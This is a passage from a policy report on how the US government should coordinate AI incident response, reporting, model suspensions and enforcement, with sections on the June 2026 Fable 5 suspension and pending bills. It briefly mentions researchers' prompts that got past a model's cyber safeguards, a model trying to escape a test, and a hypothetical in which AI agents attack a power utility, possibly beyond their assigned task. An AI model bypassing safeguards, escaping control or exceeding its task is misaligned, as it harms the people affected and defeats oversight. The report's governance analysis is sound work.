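According to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, agencies told GAO that working with companies had made the response more efficient and that a central forum for discussion had improved coordination. They also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too few records for a proper investigation. The Biden administration ended both groups' work in April 2021. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) gives more patching and fewer victims as the reasons.

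This is modest evidence in the directive's favour. Jennifer Franks of GAO told Federal News Network that the review examined how the groups came together, without a deep analysis of the technical evidence, so it cannot show how much damage they prevented. Coordination also did nothing to find the spies, who had been inside government networks for months before a private company noticed. The developer will often be the first to know about an AI incident, and even the best coordination group cannot respond until the developer reports it.

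The directive appears to remain in force in 2026. The Department of Energy's undated web page *Presidential Policy Directive 41* describes the department's duties in the present tense. This is weak evidence, because a president can replace such a directive without publishing the new text. Officials should confirm the directive's status before they need it.

Some of the posts have changed. The *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the policy group above the agencies. The Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and Congress created a National Cyber Director in 2021. If the cyber director now counts as the successor, Jay Clayton would both chair the group that settles disputes and head the office that leads on intelligence.

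A bigger gap for AI incidents is that the directive has a line of effort for the attacker and another for the victim, but none for the company whose model carried out the attack. Somebody has to find out why the model did it and whether other copies are doing the same. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover everything from preparation to reporting, but they are voluntary, so developers don't have to respond when an agency contacts them. The President could add a fourth line of effort, led by CAISI, for the model and its developer.

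### The cost of many reporting channels

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that had been proposed. Electric companies have an hour to report some attacks, banks have 36 hours, and hospitals can take up to 60 days to report a breach of patient records. The agencies also define an incident differently and ask for different details, so a company can't send every agency the same form.

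Reporting to each agency separately takes up the time of the people who understand the attack when the company needs them to respond to it. It also leaves each agency seeing only part of the pattern. If 22 agencies all shared reports directly with one another, they would need 231 links, compared with 21 if one of them collected the reports and passed them on.

Congress had tried to create such a hub in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. The act requires companies that run essential services to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24. Other agencies that receive such reports are supposed to forward them to CISA. But the companies' duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. In April 2024 CISA proposed a rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many companies objected that it was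 too broad. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and aimed for May 2026. More than three and a half years after Congress acted, no company yet had to report under the law. A response plan can rely on the 72-hour limit only if the rule has since taken effect.

New channels for reporting AI incidents are appearing before the government has merged the old ones. A developer may already owe reports to several states, and the Treasury's clearinghouse and the SI Force also seek voluntary reports. Building one intake desk now would be much easier than harmonising dozens of rules later. The desk could forward each report to everyone with a legal right to it, and a developer would meet all of its federal reporting duties by reporting once.

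### Why accident investigators do not punish

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

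Congress applied a similar principle to crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, independent since 1975, finds the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This separation makes witnesses more willing to talk and lets the board criticise the FAA, which would be hard for an office inside the FAA. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, decides that a crime may have caused a crash, the FBI takes over the lead from the board.

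If AI incident reports went straight to prosecutors, developers would probably stop reporting near misses first. A blackout is hard to hide, but the developer may be the only one who knows that a model tried and failed to escape from a test. The developer's lawyers would tell staff to write less down, and a report that should take an hour would take a week. Despite the SI Force's warning about late notification, a company that expects to be punished for its reports has a reason to decide that nothing reportable happened.

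The aviation model does not fit AI perfectly. Pilots have a strong personal interest in safety because they are on the aircraft, whereas a developer can profit from a risk that falls on other people. There are also so few frontier developers that technical details would often identify the company even if its name were removed. And if reporting an incident brought full immunity, a careless developer could avoid penalties just by reporting.

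A better rule would bar enforcers from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but they could still punish the company's conduct if they collected the same facts from logs and witnesses. Failure to report would be an offence. Congress took a similar approach in the 2022 law, which generally stops regulators from using a report to CISA against the company that sent it, but lets the police use the report to pursue the attacker. That law was written for victims of attacks, and a developer whose model caused the harm may deserve less protection.

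In 2021 President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated cyberattacks. He told it to begin with SolarWinds, but it never published a review of that breach. Some of its members came from the agencies that had run the response, so it was less independent than the transport board. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members.

### Who spoke for the government in December 2026

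On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new way for a future quantum computer to attack the standards, while the other three support their security (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). False rumours were already circulating that AI had broken RSA, one of the main methods protecting the internet today.

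AI companies had also told the government privately about weaknesses in encryption that is already in use. These weaknesses remain unpublished and are separate from the four papers. Over the next few days, officials and companies often did not make clear whether they were talking about the papers or the unpublished weaknesses.

| Speaker | Published lattice papers | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
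| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, 2 December | Not named | Affect some encryption in use, but no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NSA alone, 2 December | Not named | A "significant threat"; classified networks should upgrade faster |
| NIST, 3 December | Still confident in the new standards | Not clearly addressed |
| Britain's cyber agency, 2–3 December | Keep to existing timetables | New, valid and unrelated to the papers |
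| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Separate from the NSA's warning | Found by their own researchers |

The two American messages of 2 December are compatible. The joint statement from the NSA and the other two offices addressed how soon ordinary users might be in danger. The NSA's own release, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was for the operators of classified systems, whose secrets an enemy can record now and decrypt later. But readers had to compare the two to see this. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear that day whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's papers.

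NIST sets the civilian encryption standards, so it could have cleared this up. In a statement a day later, it mentioned "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA" without explaining whether they concerned the same thing (NIST, 2026). It then expressed confidence in the new standards and told organisations to move to them faster.

The clearest official answer came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms, and said that questions about who had found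 the weakness and why it was secret were "for NSA". The Prime Minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). One British agency had dealt with both subjects and distinguished between them, though Britain had not found out more than the United States.

In practice, the NSA spoke for the American government, although no public rule had given it that role. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST should speak for the government instead, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. He adds that vague warnings could push organisations into a rushed and expensive upgrade. While officials stayed quiet, experts guessed in public about which algorithms were affected.

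The NSA had the classified facts and the mathematicians to judge them. Naming a weak algorithm could help attackers, and NIST may not have had permission to say more. But because the NSA also spies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is keeping a weakness secret to protect the public or to exploit it. This doubt hurt NIST's reputation in 2013, when press reports suggested that the NSA had weakened a random number generator in a NIST standard. A sensible division would let the NSA check the facts and decide what must stay secret, while NIST wrote the public statement and told civilians what to do.

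The NSA had also taken over containment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at its request, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was considering further rules, including security clearances for some researchers and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled encryption exports, so this could easily become another area where agencies' responsibilities overlap.

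The response to AI-driven cyberattacks in the same week was more orderly. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about automated hacking tools such as ARTEX. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, and explains how defenders can reduce their exposure. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October, and asked victims to use its online crime centre or call a local office (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

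The two agencies roughly followed the 2016 division, with CISA helping defenders and the FBI pursuing attackers. Nobody had made a similar division for the encryption discoveries, probably because they did not look like an incident. Without an attack, neither agency was the obvious lead. An AI system can create an emergency just by making a discovery, and a new directive should cover that case too.

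Even in the more orderly response, victims had two places to report incidents. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said on 1 December that he wanted to "streamline reporting" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). A shared form sent to both agencies would be a good start.

### A utility under attack, hour by hour

Britain's cyber chief expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. CISA is already dealing with such intrusions in the United States. Suppose AI agents enter the network of an American electric utility at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. They run on a released model that a customer rents from its developer. Nobody knows yet whether the customer ordered the attack or the agents went beyond a legitimate task. The table assumes the President has appointed a coordinator at CISA, which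 has not happened.

| Hours | What happens | Who is told and who decides | How the handover could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Agents with a stolen password move from the office network toward the substation controls | Software alerts the night engineer and cuts the link between the networks | The utility turned off automatic cuts after too many false alarms |
| 1–2 | The agents had already reached two substations, and 40,000 homes lose power | The utility tells the Department of Energy, CISA and the industry's warning centre, and calls the FBI | The only engineer who understands the attack is filling in forms |
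| 2–4 | A water company in another state sees the same intruders | The coordinator at CISA matches the reports and judges their severity | The water company told only the FBI, so CISA sees one incident |
| 4–6 | A file the agents left behind contains a key to the developer's service | CISA calls the developer, which can suspend the account | CISA has no night-time number, or the developer waits for a court order |
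| 6–8 | The FBI wants the account left open to trace the customer; CISA wants it closed | The coordinator decides | The FBI refuses to accept a decision made at CISA |
| 8–12 | The agents return through thirty other accounts | The developer looks for a common pattern and sends its records to CAISI | CAISI has no formal role and nobody on duty |
| 12–24 | Other utilities need a warning, and reporters want an explanation | CISA publishes the signs of attack; the coordinator speaks for the government | The NSA classifies a vital detail, or several agencies give different accounts |

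In December 2020, the coordination group formed three days after CISA's emergency order. At that pace, it would first meet about 72 hours into this attack, so people have to make the most urgent decisions in advance. The FBI now recommends automatic containment of AI-driven attacks, with a human approving payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A utility can set its systems to disconnect automatically, and a developer can agree beforehand on what evidence would make it suspend an account immediately.

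The handover at hour six, when the FBI and CISA disagree, is the most dangerous because the AI agents keep working while officials argue. The President should set a default rule that the developer copies the account's records and then closes the account, unless the FBI persuades the coordinator that leaving it open for a fixed time, perhaps two hours, would endanger nobody. The FBI can appeal to the White House, but the account stays closed during the appeal. The FBI will sometimes lose a suspect as a result, which seems acceptable when homes have no electricity.

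The plan would also fail if the attackers had downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines. There would be no account to suspend, and the model's developer might be in another country. Containment would depend entirely on the victims, so the warning to other utilities would have to go out much earlier than hour twelve. CISA would need enough people to write it. Its acting director once told staff, in a memo quoted by the Daily Herald, that about 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant.

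The cause may still be uncertain on Sunday. If the customer planned the attack, the FBI should lead the investigation. If the agents acted on their own, the engineers' questions matter more, and an early criminal inquiry could stop the developer's staff from answering them. A reasonable solution is to follow the rule for air crashes, where safety investigators lead until the Attorney General decides that a crime may have been the cause. Both teams should get copies of the records from the start, so that neither loses evidence if the lead changes.

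By then the coordinator may want the model taken off the market until someone understands what it did. The coordinator would have no power to order that and would have to ask the developer to do it.

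## Assigning the power to block models and punish violations

A coordinator who can only ask a developer to withdraw a model depends on the developer's goodwill. Congress could authorize orders instead, but it would have to decide who may order a halt, on whose findings, by what standard, how fast, and with what appeal. It should answer these questions differently for penalties, because a halt prevents harm that may be hours away, while a penalty addresses past conduct. It would probably work best to let one federal official stop a model quickly and briefly on the testers' evidence, and to have other people decide more slowly whether the developer deserves punishment.

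### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. In response, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

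After Amazon's report reached the administration, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

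Press reports attributed the order to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The department published neither the letter nor its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reached the same conclusion. Under the department's export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, requiring it to apply for a licence immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

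It is uncertain whether export control law covers this case. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers while customers use the model. Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Just Security adds that the power to send these letters concerns activities linked to weapons of mass destruction. Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so Anthropic could not easily have asked a judge whether the evidence justified the ban.

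The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the method could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could also find them, and every model the company tried could write the same code. This evidence is detailed, but it comes from the party with the most to lose from the ban, and the government released no evidence to counter it.

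After two weeks of talks, Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day, nineteen days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important models and computing power for testing them.

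Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Outsiders therefore have to guess which concession ended the ban. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a bipartisan group of House members had asked Commerce what standards and evidence it had used.

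An inventory of federal powers should therefore list Commerce's power to halt a model as disputed. Lutnick found something close to that power in a law Congress wrote for other purposes, and no court has decided whether he was right.

### Rule by phone call

Before the ban on Fable had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time officials had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to advise against even a staged launch until other agencies had agreed. Gizmodo reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

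The limits ended on 8 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI any approval, saying that OpenAI did not need one (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If that is right, OpenAI also had no decision to appeal. Executive Order 14409, signed that June, disclaims any licensing requirement, but Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objected that the disclaimer means nothing if officials can suddenly restrict a model that skipped their review.

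The best-known critique of this style of government, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), predates both cases. In May the White House had invited the heads of several AI companies to watch President Trump sign an earlier version of the order, but it cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the President that morning. The paper points out that the draft was already voluntary and mostly concerned the government's own defences. It argues that the draft's opponents objected less to coercion than to the government having any settled role.

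Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that if the order were cancelled, officials would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Large companies might hesitate to adopt new models if they could not tell what risks they were taking. In an emergency, the White House would improvise under heavy political pressure and probably overreach. Trump signed a version of the order a week after the article appeared, and Lutnick's letter followed ten days later. The suspension fits their prediction fairly well, but one case cannot prove the argument.

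There is still a serious case for letting officials act quickly and informally. Lutnick acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon. If the flaw had been as grave as Sacks believed, attackers could have used it during a month of hearings. Officials who can phone a company can also ask for something milder than a ban, such as a staged release, and can respond to a danger that no statute defines. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticises a separate White House request to Anthropic as improvised, but still maintains that private companies should not decide alone how to release models that matter to national security.

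But Commerce could act quickly in June because a statute let it issue a letter that takes effect at once. The informal features of the case, such as the missing reasons and the unpublished standard, saved little time and may well have prolonged the dispute, since Anthropic had to work out what the government was worried about before it could fix it. Congress could keep the letter's immediate effect and require written reasons within two days. In August, a group of senators similarly asked for a framework in law that would still let the government act quickly on genuine risks (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

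Acting on a phone call also gives the caller great influence. Amazon's researchers may have been right to raise the alarm, but Amazon sells its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic. An official who receives such a report should have to send it to a tester before acting or, if there is no time, immediately afterwards.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

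On the evidence Anthropic describes, Lutnick could not have met that standard in June. Supporters of the standard could call this a strength, since officials should not withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users over a few minor flaws. However, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. Before release, a tester can show that a model can help with an attack, but usually cannot show that somebody is about to use it for one. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

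The evidence required to halt a model should probably depend on the length of the halt, because a short halt costs much less than a long one. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its developer and users $100 million over two weeks, and that the halt would prevent a $1 billion loss. A two-week halt is then worth ordering if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent. A three-day halt costs about $21 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance is a little over 2 percent. The figures are invented, but they support requiring only credible evidence for the first few days and stronger evidence for every extension.

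The power should also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that unreleased models could leak or be misused inside the company, and proposed assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). An official who may act only when a model is released would miss those dangers.

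### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December.

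| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce, with rule-making powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Blocking a model | Government can block a dangerous one | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
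| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Conditions for approval | Binding standards set by the government |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer without approval has to wait, so an understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Under FRONTIER, a model can presumably go on sale unless somebody objects, so the same shortage of staff would let dangerous models through. SAFE is closer to MONITOR, since models must meet government standards and evaluators must test them before they are used, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

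The July version of FRONTIER gave the clearest figure for penalties, a maximum of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)), though Trahan may have changed it since. The sponsors of SAFE promise civil penalties in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and their draft would also make developers liable when a model harms third parties in ways nobody intended. MONITOR's strongest sanction may be withholding approval, because a developer that cannot sell its newest model could lose far more than a regulator would fine it.

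Hashim and colleagues give a start date only for SAFE, and they consider that date the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. A company working at Anthropic's 2025 pace would release about six major models in that time. The measures may take even longer to begin, given the delays to the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

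Giving the Secretary the emergency power first makes sense if the testing system needs time. But for those 18 months, Lutnick or a successor would hold a stronger version of the power he used in June, without most of the testing that should inform its use. Congress could reduce this danger by making the duty to give reasons and the right to appeal take effect on the same day as the power to halt.

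### Preemption

None of the three bills would preempt (override) stronger state laws, though earlier versions of FRONTIER would have. In June, Trahan and Obernolte published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call (2026)). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought it could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

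The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, kept preemption but narrowed it. The reports that developers now owe to states would have gone to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Some safety advocates welcomed the changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the loss of state safeguards and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

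The case for preemption is that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. If two states required incompatible tests, the developer would have to build two versions or leave one market, and the strictest state would often set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a draft statute that a patchwork of rules fragments safety practices and burdens small companies and open-source developers most. Ball would let states keep regulating how people use AI and have the federal government regulate how companies build it. The sponsors of the July bill also wanted uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

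The three state laws passed so far cover similar ground, so a large developer can probably satisfy them with much the same documents. That could change if twenty more states pass laws, and Congress can more easily agree on one rule before they do. Preemption may also be needed to win Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. If Republicans are staying away because the bill drops preemption, the states may keep their laws simply because Congress passes no federal law.

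The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. Most duties in a bill like SAFE start 18 months after it passes. If Congress overrode state laws on the day of passage, developers could spend a year and a half with no binding duty to report incidents to anyone. As a compromise, Congress could preempt each state duty only when its federal version takes effect. California's incident-reporting rule would then lapse on the day a federal office started receiving reports.

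### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides enforcement by product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities in the member states supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models, such as software that screens job applicants. When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

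The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but it can demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through outside experts. An independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by warning the AI Office about a model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

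The maximum European fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that is $900 million. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a single violation would have to last 900 days to cost as much. California's limit of $1 million per violation would be negligible for a company that size. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a European fine, so a developer can have its case heard by a body other than the one that punished it.

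National authorities have less to enforce for now because the EU moved to delay most of the rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026. They can already act against banned uses. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, the law lets it ask the AI Office to get it from the developer. American agencies have no such procedure.

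The United States could copy the boundary between models and uses, which resembles Ball's division between federal and state powers, but this boundary is less reliable for AI agents. When an agent breaks into a company's network, the cause may lie in the model, the software around it or the customer's instructions, and investigators may need weeks to find out which. The AI Office's new powers are also only four months old, so the United States can study their design but has little evidence of their results.

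### Should the tester also punish?

The AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the rules, and CAISI would come close to doing both under SAFE. Combining these roles can save time because the people who found the danger can explain it directly to the person who decides, without having to persuade a second agency to trust their methods. Expertise is also scarce, and a separate enforcer would have to hire its own specialists or rely on the testers anyway.

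Putting testing and enforcement in the same department does not guarantee either benefit. CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, yet he sent Anthropic no test results with his letter. American bank supervisors can both examine banks and issue orders to them, but after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not made the bank fix known problems quickly enough. An examiner who works with a company for years may become reluctant to issue orders to it.

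The strongest argument for separating testing from enforcement is that engineers will tell a tester less if the tester can use it in a case against their employer. Pilots report near misses to NASA rather than the FAA for the same reason. Supporters of a joint body can reply that the law should require access, as it does for banks. That would stop developers from shutting testers out, but even full access to a company's records would not reveal concerns that engineers decided not to write down.

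Separating testing from enforcement also protects the evidence from bias. A body that has publicly halted a model has a reason to defend the test that led to the halt, even after another team fails to reproduce the result. A single body that does both could address this problem by having an outside group, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, run the second test.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would separate the roles by leaving tests to independent organisations. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues that competing licensed organisations can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law, and that the government can revoke the licences of any that prove unreliable. But these organisations may also compete by being lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims already rest on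 companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract could still work out what would please the client. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to assign the evaluator.

The arguments for combining testing with enforcement are mostly about halting models, while those for separating them are mostly about penalties. Congress can therefore have the tester work closely with the official who orders halts, while giving neither a role in punishing violations.

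| Question | Suspension of June 2026 | Proposed emergency halt | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary, reportedly | Commerce Secretary, or a named deputy at night | An independent commission or a court |
| On whose findings? | Amazon's report | CAISI's, even if the first warning came from elsewhere | Investigators' own evidence |
| By what standard? | None published | Credible evidence of severe harm, and stronger evidence for an extension | Proof that the developer broke a legal duty |
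| How fast? | About a day | Hours, but the order lapses after three days unless a repeat test supports it | Months |
| What appeal? | Negotiation | A federal appeals court within a week, while the model stays off | An ordinary appeal |

Three days would be too short for a full assessment, but should be enough to try to reproduce one reported finding if the person who reported it shares the method. If CAISI had done this over the weekend after 12 June and found what Anthropic later reported, Fable would have been back by Tuesday. If it had confirmed Sacks's account, Lutnick would have had much better grounds for keeping the model off.

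Penalties should depend more on what a developer hid or failed to do than on what its model turned out to be capable of. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a similar approach, in which agencies define the hazards, independent examiners check the safeguards, and companies that conceal known risks face real consequences. Under this approach, an engineer who reports a worrying result would be protecting their employer.

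### One enforcer or several

A single federal enforcer would interpret the law consistently. Its lawyers could obtain the security clearances needed to read the NSA's test results, which few state officials hold. A developer that settled a case would know it was over. If all fifty state attorneys general could sue, a company might face a new lawsuit every time it drew bad press, because many of them are elected and some plan to run for governor.

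Supporters of state enforcement can answer that a single federal enforcer works for the President. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months before the June suspension, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but a president can use federal enforcement to punish companies he dislikes and protect those he likes. A state attorney general can sue when the federal government does not act.

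However, state enforcement helps only when the federal government neglects to enforce the rules. If the federal government is too harsh on a company, more enforcers make things worse, and the company needs to go to court.

For this reason, and because every extra veto blocks more safe models, states should not have the power to halt a model nationwide. If the federal government and three states each independently blocked one in ten safe models, together they would block about 34 percent of them. A state that believes a model is dangerous should be able to demand a prompt written answer from the Commerce Secretary.

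The power to punish violations is easier to share than the power to block models. The July version of FRONTIER would have replaced some state rules with a federal one but let state attorneys general opt in to enforcing it, so preemption does not have to leave a single enforcer. The federal law on children's online privacy offers a workable model. It requires a state to notify the FTC before suing and bars the state from suing a company over violations that the FTC is already pursuing in court. For frontier AI, a state could give the Justice Department 60 days' notice before suing. If the department brought the case, the state would wait for the result. If the department did not act, the state could sue on its own.

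## Staff, money and reviews that keep the division working

A law can name one official to coordinate tests, another to halt models and a commission to punish violations, and still change very little. When an NSA engineer is on loan to a testing team, a manager at the NSA still decides on the engineer's next promotion. The head of a nuclear laboratory gets money from congressional committees that care mostly about nuclear weapons. If neither gains anything by helping the coordinator, they will help only when they have time to spare. Congress dealt with this problem in the armed forces by making joint duty a condition of promotion to general or admiral, but it has had much less success with civilians.

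### Joint duty in the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have made the most serious civilian attempt. A scheme they started in 2000 was not linked to promotion, and many employees thought taking part would hurt their careers. In the 2004 intelligence reform, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to copy the military's rules as far as practicable and to require service in more than one agency for some senior posts.

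*Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty* (Hayden, McConnell and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials argued for months about who could waive the new requirement. Its four authors had all held senior posts in the agencies or run the programme. The dispute arose because section 1018 of the 2004 Act preserved department heads' choice of senior civilians. The Director's office asked the White House to decide, and the White House told it to work the matter out with the departments. The result was a voluntary agreement that agency officials called a "treaty".

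One agency head called the method of filling posts "post and pray". An agency advertised a vacancy, each of the other agencies chose competitively among its own volunteers, and the first agency then held another competition among those chosen. Managers had little reason to put forward their best people, whom they could lose for up to two years. The agencies could not order most of their civilians to take a joint post, as the armed services could with their officers.

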